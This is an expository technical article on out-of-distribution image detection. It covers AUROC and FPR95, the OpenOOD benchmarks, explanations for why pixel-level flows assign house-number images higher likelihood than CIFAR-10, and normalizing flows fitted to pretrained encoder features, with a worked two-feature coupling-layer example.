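# Out-of-distribution image detection with density models on pretrained features and with perturbed-output training

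## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will also assign one of those ten labels to a house number or an X-ray, often with high confidence, so its users need a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical example in which a classifier identifies bacteria in a patient's blood from their DNA. It can identify only the kinds in its training set, and the paper cites estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria still unknown to science.

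A density model, which estimates the probability density of its training data, is an obvious choice for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The density it assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood, and it should be low for unfamiliar inputs. With images, however, the model often gives higher likelihood to pictures of another kind than to pictures like those it was trained on. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to fit the density model to features, the numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image, instead of to pixels. The other applies to models that reconstruct their input, and uses altered versions of the model's own outputs in training so that a poor reconstruction is a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image.

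### The task and Bishop's rule

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual formulation, in which a detector consists of a scoring function and a threshold. Developers normally fit the detector on in-distribution (ID) data alone. At test time, the detector computes a score for each new image and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

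An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, a change in what it shows, or covariate shift, a change in how it looks while its content stays the same. For a classifier whose classes run from airplane to truck and include dogs, a picture of an apple is an example of semantic shift, and a blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues class the blurred dog as ID because the classifier should still call it a dog, so by their standard a detector that flags it as OOD has made a mistake.

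Density-based OOD detection goes back to 1994, when Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel inputs as an important source of error in industrial neural networks and tested a numerical measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The method estimates the density p(x) of the training inputs and treats any input whose density falls below a threshold as novel. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) mentions a typical threshold, chosen so that 95% of the probability lies where the density is above it. A developer can estimate this threshold by scoring held-out ID images and taking the value that 5% of them fall below. The logarithm of the density ranks images in the same order and is easier to compute with, so most methods report the log-likelihood.

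By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the ID and OOD densities were both known, the best possible test of an input x would threshold the ratio p(OOD)/p(ID), evaluated at x. The OOD density is unknown, but Bishop's argument assumes that it is a constant c over the region in question. The ratio is then c/p(x), where p(x) is the ID density, and it is large exactly where p(x) is small, so a detector can look for low ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that under the same assumption, no other score ranks ID and OOD inputs better than the ID density.

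The rule depends largely on the assumption that OOD data are uniformly distributed. Real OOD images are photographs and drawings, with edges and smooth patches, and they do not spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels. Whether data are uniform also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which stretching the axis, without changing the order of any points, reverses which of two points is denser. So the same rule might do badly on pixels and well on another representation of the image.

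### Four kinds of model and the scores they yield

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, over the training set. The OOD score is the same error on a new image. Ideally, the code has room only for the regularities of the training images, so the autoencoder rebuilds images with other regularities poorly. The idea is old, and *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* describes one example, the Kohonen novelty filter, an autoencoder that exposes the novel parts of an input through the difference between input and output. Autoencoders remain a common baseline. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one among its fifteen detectors, with the warning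 that a highly expressive autoencoder may rebuild some OOD inputs as faithfully as in-distribution ones.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is the probabilistic version. For each image x it produces a distribution over codes, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian, and for each code z a distribution over images, p(x | z). A fixed distribution p(z), the prior, describes how codes are spread overall. The likelihood of an image is the average of p(x | z) over all codes under the prior, which is out of reach in high dimensions. Training therefore maximises a lower bound, which Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, write in this form:

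log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E, taken over codes drawn from q(z | x), is the reconstruction term. It is high when x has high probability given its codes. The subtracted term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes for x is from the prior, and is zero only when the two are identical. A detector can use the whole bound to approximate the likelihood, or use the reconstruction term alone as a probabilistic form of reconstruction error. Xiao and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing many codes and weighting them. They report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

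A normalizing flow does away with the bound. It is an invertible network f that maps each input to a point of the same dimension, and training pushes those points towards a simple distribution with a known density g, generally a Gaussian. The density of the input then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if f(x) = 2x and the output follows a standard Gaussian, the inputs occupy half the width, so their density is twice as high and the correction adds log 2. Training maximises log p(x) over the training set, and the OOD score for a new input is its exact log p(x). This method restricts the architecture, because every layer must be invertible and have a determinant that takes little compute, and the network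 cannot compress its input.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step mixes an example with Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen level, and the network predicts the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. Averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, this error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, much as in a VAE. Järve and colleagues derive a way to compute the likelihood itself, which Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) also use in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The predicted noise, suitably rescaled, estimates the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. That gradient defines a differential equation that carries an input smoothly to pure noise, where the density is a known Gaussian. Solving the equation, and adding up how much it spreads or squeezes neighbouring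 points along the way, gives the log-likelihood up to numerical error. A normalizing flow does the same calculation in discrete steps. A diffusion model can also serve as a reconstruction detector, which adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original.

### Encoders

Except when it refers to half of an autoencoder, "encoder" here means any pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of features and has no decoder to reconstruct the image. Among the encoders that Ding and colleagues test, a ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized vision transformer) outputs 768 numbers and a ResNet-50d (a convolutional network) outputs 2,048. For comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

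A supervised encoder is trained to predict the labels of images, and its features are the values in the layer just before the prediction. These features tend to keep what separates the labelled classes, and the training does not reward keeping much else. A self-supervised encoder needs no labels, because its training task comes from the images themselves. For example, MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, and DINO learns by giving matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Because the images don't need labels, the training sets can be very large. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images and its successor DINOv3 from about 1.7 billion. Both are commonly used "frozen", meaning without further training. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits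 its detectors to frozen features of this kind without using labels.

Large-scale pretraining makes it less clear what counts as "unfamiliar". The density model trains on ID data only, but the encoder's training set may well have contained the classes that the benchmark calls OOD. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about models trained on captioned images, which can recognise concepts outside a benchmark's list of classes. They collected 30,752 images outside the familiar ImageNet categories, and the 37 models they tested recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of them. With a pretrained encoder, then, OOD is relative to the ID set the developer chose, and some of a detector's success may come from what the encoder had already learned about the OOD classes.

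### Image sets and the OpenOOD benchmark

Most experiments take one public image set as ID and others as OOD. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset covering 200 of those classes. The sets differ in resolution, so a detector could do well by responding only to sharpness. Barkley and colleagues guard against this in their small-image tests by shrinking every image to the lowest resolution among the sets, then enlarging it to the encoder's input size.

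The OpenOOD benchmark fixes these pairings so that results from different methods are comparable. Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods and sorts its OOD sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from them.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
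| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. Many papers add ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside the 1,000 classes that a standard classifier assigns to one of those classes with high confidence.

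The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is less firm than the table suggests. The first release, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found the classes too varied to divide the datasets by meaning, so they divided them by how well existing detectors performed, which makes near-OOD hard partly by construction. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, while version 1.5 counts them as far-OOD. Near-OOD averages from two papers may therefore cover different images.

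The ID data also has flaws. An earlier project rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and could not confidently place 2,597 of them in any of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these individually, confirmed 655 as OOD, found that 962 did show one of the classes, and left the rest undecided. The 655 now form an unusually hard test set, because people had once accepted every image in it as belonging to ImageNet.

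### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID images get familiarity scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD images get 5 and 2. The detector orders five of the six ID-OOD pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 4 and 5, so its AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to rank OOD images as more familiar. Zhang and colleagues report that on ImageNet-1K, a simple baseline that flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low reaches 76% on near-OOD and 85% on far-OOD. ASH, a stronger method that prunes the classifier's internal activations, reaches 78% and 96%.

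FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 images, no combination of model and detector got below 51%. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the positive class, which would make FPR95 the share of ID images flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC.

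Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are, but in use, the fraction of flagged images that are actually OOD depends heavily on it. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 20% receives 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it flags 800 of the OOD images and 4,950 of the 99,000 ID images, so about 14% of the flagged images are OOD. If half the images were OOD, that figure would be 94% at the same threshold.

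A better detector barely helps here. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero, which would catch all 1,000 OOD images, would be right in only 17% of its alarms, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of ID images. An operator who expects few OOD images has to move the threshold, perhaps to accept 99.9% of ID images, which would leave 99 false alarms. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector would still catch at that setting.

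## Why do pixel models give unfamiliar images high likelihood?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure of Bishop's rule in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave much higher likelihood, on average, to images from SVHN, a set of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN test images 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per image.

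Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) computed AUROCs for the same pair in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Glow scored 5.5% and RealNVP, a similar flow, scored 6.0%. With the sets swapped, they scored 99.1% and 98.4%. Nalisnick and colleagues had also found this asymmetry, since a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood. Reversing the score would therefore improve detection when CIFAR-10 is ID but ruin it when SVHN is ID. It would also not help with CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two flows scored 53% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

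The effect occurs across several pairs of datasets and kinds of model. Nalisnick and colleagues found it with Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) against MNIST, with CelebA against SVHN, and with ImageNet against both CIFAR datasets and SVHN. It also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows left the gap almost unchanged. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the effect in rectified flows, a newer relative of diffusion models. A good explanation has to cover all these models and account for why the failure occurs in only one direction.

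### Smooth images and predictable pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation concerns variance. Let p be the model's density, p* the training distribution and q the OOD distribution, and suppose that p* and q have the same mean. Expanding log p around that mean to second order gives:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and the Σ terms are the covariance matrices of the two distributions. For a flow that stretches space equally everywhere and maps to a Gaussian, the second derivatives are negative for any weights, so the distribution with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels.

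This account predicts that the failure occurs in only one direction and that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood. The second prediction held for both datasets. But the expansion is accurate only near the mean, and the calculation treats pixels as uncorrelated, whereas later explanations rely mainly on the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced that correlation through the layers of a flow. A coupling layer, the building block of Glow and RealNVP, leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and rewrites the other part, x_b:

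y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the visible pixels x_a alone. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the s values, so large scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify x_b + t, where x_b are the hidden pixels, which moves the output away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the likelihood. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only if −t is close to x_b, meaning the network predicts the hidden pixels well from the visible ones. In RealNVP's checkerboard layers, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour. Copying these neighbours predicts hidden pixels well in images of clothes, digits and faces, and best in images with large even patches, such as house numbers.

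Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they split the image into top and bottom halves, which made neighbouring pixels mostly useless for prediction. They trained a three-layer flow with this split on Fashion-MNIST and gave it an MNIST digit. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second reconstructed the top half almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothes could not work out the top of a digit from its bottom, so they conclude that the first layer had encoded the top half in the bottom half and the second had decoded it. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers hampers both mechanisms, and it raised the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST above that of MNIST. For flows trained on CelebA, it narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

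Training a model to give its training images high likelihood does very little to limit the likelihood of OOD images, even though a density must integrate to one. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density p, finite training set, finite set of OOD images and number c, however large, there is another density that equals p on every training image and is at least c on every OOD image. The construction leaves p unchanged inside a ball around each training image, with the balls small enough that together they hold at most half the probability. It spreads the remaining probability, at least one half, evenly over tiny balls around the OOD images with a total volume of 1/(2c). The density there is at least ½ ÷ 1/(2c) = c.

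This density would be useless as a model, since it is zero for almost any new image of the same kind as the training images. But its training likelihood is the same as before, so the training objective alone does not limit the density of OOD images. The architecture and the optimisation determine where the rest of the probability goes.

Flows can separate the datasets when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. But the separation did not extend to other datasets. A flow trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

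Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) argue more generally, in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, that convolutional models learn low-level features common to all natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood. To test this, they measured how much each pixel differs from the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and summed the log probabilities over the image. This score contains no information about objects, yet its Spearman correlation with the likelihoods of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 exceeded 0.83 (1 means identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). They also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture visibly shows the object from the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated strongly with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes (above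 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the image that supplied the phases (below 0.05).

Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection, ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 between every pair of models. SVHN images rank above CIFAR-10 images whichever dataset the model was trained on, which explains the asymmetry. The 99% AUROC of a Glow trained on SVHN is therefore no evidence that the model has learned what house numbers look like. The smoothness explanation also predicts near-chance performance when two datasets are equally smooth, and Schirrmeister and colleagues measured an AUROC of 51.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

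Convolutions are part of the cause, because they work on small neighbourhoods. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from 15% to 81%, although the model fitted its own data worse (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9). But convolutions can't be the whole cause, because iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence and has neither convolutions nor coupling layers, also tends to give simple images higher density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared each ranking with how well the images compress as JPEG files. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT. They also trained a Glow on a single training image, the most complex according to a Glow trained on the full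 set. The two models' rankings of the test images still correlated at 0.84 to 0.89, so the ranking doesn't come from an abundance of simple training images.

An identity from information theory, which *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) applies to the problem, ties these findings together. For any dataset with distribution q, the average log-likelihood under a model p is:

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

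The first term measures how badly the model fits the dataset, and H(q) is the dataset's entropy, which is low for simple images. A simple dataset can therefore score higher than the training data, even though the model fits it worse, if the difference in entropy exceeds the difference in fit. Low-level features shared by the two datasets keep the difference in fit small. When the model is trained on the simpler dataset instead, the more complex dataset has both the worse fit and the higher entropy, so it scores lower.

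### High density with little probability

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate images of house numbers, although it gives them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can hold almost no probability if it is small enough.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has log density −1,536 log 2π − r²/2 at distance r from the origin, so its density is highest at the origin. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie near radius √3,072 ≈ 55, where the log density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin. Practically no sample falls near the origin because halving the radius of a ball in this space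 divides its volume by 2^3,072, or about e^2,129, which outweighs any gain in density.

The thin shell near radius 55 is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes that image models behave similarly, and that a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set instead of whether its density is high. Uniform grey images fit the analogy well. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model assigned one such image 0.589 bits per dimension, a much higher density than it assigned to CIFAR-10 or SVHN images.

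*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) relates volume to local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary while staying in a dense region. It illustrates this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. For example, the main Gaussian might hold 99.9% of the probability and have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001, making it nearly a flat disc. The other would hold 0.1% and have standard deviations of 0.0001, 1 and 0.0001, making it nearly a line. The density at the centre of each is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations, so the line is about ten times as dense as the disc, though only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Each further dimension lost would multiply the density by another 10,000. In images, where many dimensions may be missing,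 a region could therefore have a higher density even if its probability were vanishingly small.

This also explains the direction of the failure. If the OOD images varied in more ways than the training images, a high density would extend over a large volume and take up much of the probability, so the model would generate such images. To explain why the dense region contains house numbers in particular, Kamkari and colleagues rely instead on the work on low-level features.

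Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, adding the dimension condition raised the AUROC for SVHN from 6.3% to 93.6%, and for CelebA from 39.1% to 65.5%. With a flow trained on SVHN, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 stayed at 98.7%. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the best pair of likelihood and dimension thresholds at each false-positive rate, and a developer without OOD images could not know which pair that is.

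### True density or modelling error?

In the Gaussian example, the density at the origin really is high. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the true CIFAR-10 density is zero for images of house numbers, because no sample from that distribution would ever be one. In their view, a model that gives these images high density is therefore wrong. If the true density were positive, the two kinds of image would overlap, and no detector could separate them perfectly, even if it knew the density exactly. They concede that nobody can test the premise that the true distribution contains no house numbers.

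They also find the typical set arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. So the typical set's small size and high probability are not enough to justify calling everything outside it OOD.

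A very small error in the model can make unfamiliar images more likely than genuine ones. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 images of house numbers. Each house number then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left for each genuine image. Yet the log-likelihood of the genuine images has dropped only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are still genuine. With only 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough. Neither held-out likelihood nor sample quality would reveal such an error, so improving either need not produce a better detector.

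Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor fit is to blame, because a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gives its own samples lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. That objection seems weak, because the same thing happens in the million-image example, where the model's samples are nearly all genuine images and are still less probable than the house numbers. Both accounts locate the problem in a region with hardly any probability, and they differ mainly on whether to call that a bad fit. The question is still open, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations.

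Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that, even with a perfect model, any score computed from the density alone does no better than chance against some OOD distributions. For example, moving every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto one diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, produces a different distribution. The samples' log densities under the original Gaussian are distributed exactly as before, so the AUROC is 50%. A claim that likelihood works therefore needs an assumption about the OOD data.

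### Coordinates and the uniform assumption

An image's density also depends on the choice of coordinates. By the change-of-variables formula, re-encoding an image divides its density by the factor by which the new encoding stretches the space around it. If a new file format doubled the spacing between dark pixel values and squeezed the bright ones together to make room, the picture on the screen would stay the same. But an image whose values are all dark would lose exactly one bit per dimension of log-likelihood, which is nearly the whole gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

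*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* gives the extreme case of this. In one dimension, replacing each value with the share of the distribution below it makes the data uniform, and a similar construction works in any number of dimensions if the density is positive throughout a convex region. Every point then has a density of 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single any out. Other re-encodings can produce any ranking, even when the model is perfect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a density of zero remains zero in all coordinates, so images that are impossible under the training distribution cannot move up the ranking. The reply is sound, but it depends on their untestable premise and helps little in practice, because a flow gives every image a positive density.

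What would have to be true for low density to be the right score? Järve and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let p_I and p_O be the ID and OOD densities. Then:

P(OOD | x) = α p_O(x) / [α p_O(x) + (1 − α) p_I(x)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_I(x) shows that this probability depends on x only through the ratio r(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x), and rises with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the best possible test. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any score that orders inputs as r does is also optimal. Low ID density gives that order if r is a decreasing function of p_I alone, which requires all images with the same ID density to have the same OOD density. Bishop's constant OOD density meets this condition.

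In pixel space, uniformly distributed images are static. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow assigned random inputs 15.773 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images, so likelihood would easily separate the two. The rule therefore works when the assumption holds. It is even correct to accept house numbers more readily than CIFAR-10 photographs when the alternative is static, because house numbers resemble static less. Real OOD sets violate the assumption systematically. A smooth photograph of an aeroplane and a house number may have the same density under the model, but only the house number could come from SVHN. Because SVHN and MNIST consist of simple images, the OOD density is concentrated where pixel models already assign a high ID density.

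Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD data uniform. The construction described above would do this for a single known OOD distribution with suitable density, and the ID density in the new coordinates would be proportional to p_I/p_O. But anyone who knew p_O could compute that ratio directly. Without p_O, a developer can only look for coordinates in which the OOD data is closer to uniform. Järve and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both tried the features of pretrained networks for this.

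Other methods still model pixels but correct the score. Likelihood ratios divide by the density from a second, more general model, and complexity correction adjusts for how well the image compresses. Typicality tests flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, but they miss OOD images whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. With a Glow trained on Tiny Images as the second model, Schirrmeister and colleagues raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 8.8% to 93.9%, but for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only from 51.7% to 66.8%. Such corrections can also make detection worse where plain likelihood works. On a flow trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as OOD, Kamkari and colleagues found that complexity correction lowered the AUROC from 98.7% to 77.1%, and a likelihood ratio of the kind Ren and colleagues proposed lowered it to 30.2%. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox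 in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of ID examples. The method works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that its detection ability comes mostly from the comparison with the bank.

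## How does a normalizing flow on pretrained features detect unfamiliar images?

A flow trained on pixels gets much of its likelihood from predicting each pixel from its neighbours, which works on unfamiliar images too. One remedy is to train the flow on features instead. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a feature vector, and the flow learns the density of the ID vectors. The detector then applies Bishop's rule to the features, flagging a new image if its vector has low density.

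### The procedure

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) describes a version that works with any pretrained classifier. The developer freezes the classifier, passes the ID training images through it, and keeps the activations of the layer just before the class scores. In a ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers per image. The developer then divides each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains, and trains a flow to maximise the average log-likelihood of the resulting vectors. Training the flow requires no labels beyond those already used to train the classifier.

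The threshold has to be set on held-out ID images. During training, a flow comes to fit its training vectors better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training vectors would reject too many new ID images. Scoring an image takes one pass through the classifier, which has to run anyway, and one through the flow.

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), which tests OOD detection in street scenes, used an early detector of this kind and lists several advantages. Features follow a simpler distribution than images, so a smaller flow can fit them in less time. The flow's weights summarise the training set, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector stores the training vectors. The developer can also choose the flow's settings by the likelihood it assigns to held-out ID data, without OOD images. Cook and colleagues' results later cast doubt on that last advantage.

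### What pooling removes

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. Each filter in the last layer, usually called a channel, produces a small map of how strongly some pattern is present at each position. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet-50's last maps are 7 by 7, so pooling replaces 49 values with one in each of the 2,048 channels. If a channel responds to wheels, moving a wheel across the image moves the high values in the map but leaves the map's mean about the same. Features that change little when an object moves within the image are called spatially invariant.

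Pooling removes the neighbouring pixels that a pixel flow relies on. Each number in a pooled vector measures a different pattern, averaged over the whole image, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. To predict the hidden half of the vector from the visible half, the flow has to learn which patterns occur together in the ID images, as wheels and windscreens might. An unfamiliar image may combine patterns differently, and the prediction then fails.

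This argument covers only shortcuts that depend on position. Some features may be correlated in every image the encoder processes, and a flow can exploit those correlations on both ID and OOD images. Pooling also doesn't prevent one coupling layer from encoding half of its input in the other half for the next layer to decode. Kirichenko and colleagues found this second mechanism in pixel flows.

The invariance is also incomplete. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed CIFAR-10 images in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from its pooled output alone. It was right every time, even on a 7-by-7 grid. When they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on that grid fell to about 21%, so the network had used different channels for different positions. Ordinary classifiers have no reason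 to report position, but they are not fully invariant either. When images were shifted by up to 8 pixels, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same label as before only 70% of the time, and one trained on ImageNet 90% of the time.

Some tasks need the position information that pooling discards. A scratch on a factory part covers a small area, and averaging over the whole image could hide it. *Multi-Flow* (2025), a method for finding industrial defects, therefore fits its flow to unpooled feature maps and scores each position separately.

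### A coupling layer with two features

The change-of-variables formula works for a feature vector as it does for an image. The log-likelihood is the log density of the flow's output under a standard Gaussian, plus the log-determinant of the flow's matrix of partial derivatives. Computing the determinant of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix for every image would be slow. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid this with the affine coupling layer, which leaves one part of the vector, x_a, unchanged and turns the other part, x_b, into y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)). The unchanged part does not depend on x_b, and each number in y_b depends on only one number in x_b, so the matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These are 1 for each number in x_a and exp(s) for each number in x_b, so the log-determinant is the sum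 of the s values. The layer is also easy to invert, since x_b = y_b · exp(−s(x_a)) − t(x_a). Neither calculation requires inverting s or t, so both can be neural networks of any complexity. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts so that x_a is changed too. The log-determinants of all the layers are added together.

Suppose an encoder produces only two features. Over the ID images, x1 follows a standard Gaussian, and x2 is about twice x1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that value. A coupling layer that has learned this would use t = −2·x1 and s = log 2, which gives:

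y1 = x1

y2 = 2(x2 − 2·x1)

The factor of 2 turns the spread of 0.5 into a spread of 1, so for ID images y1 and y2 are independent standard Gaussians. The log-determinant is log 2, and the log-likelihood becomes:

log p(x) = −log 2π − (y1² + y2²)/2 + log 2

An ID image with features (1, 2.2) has outputs (1, 0.4). Its log-likelihood is −1.84 − 0.58 + 0.69, or about −1.7. An OOD image with features (1, −1) has outputs (1, −6), and its log-likelihood is −1.84 − 18.5 + 0.69, or about −19.6. In this example, 95% of ID images score above −4.1, so a detector with that threshold would accept the first image and flag the second.

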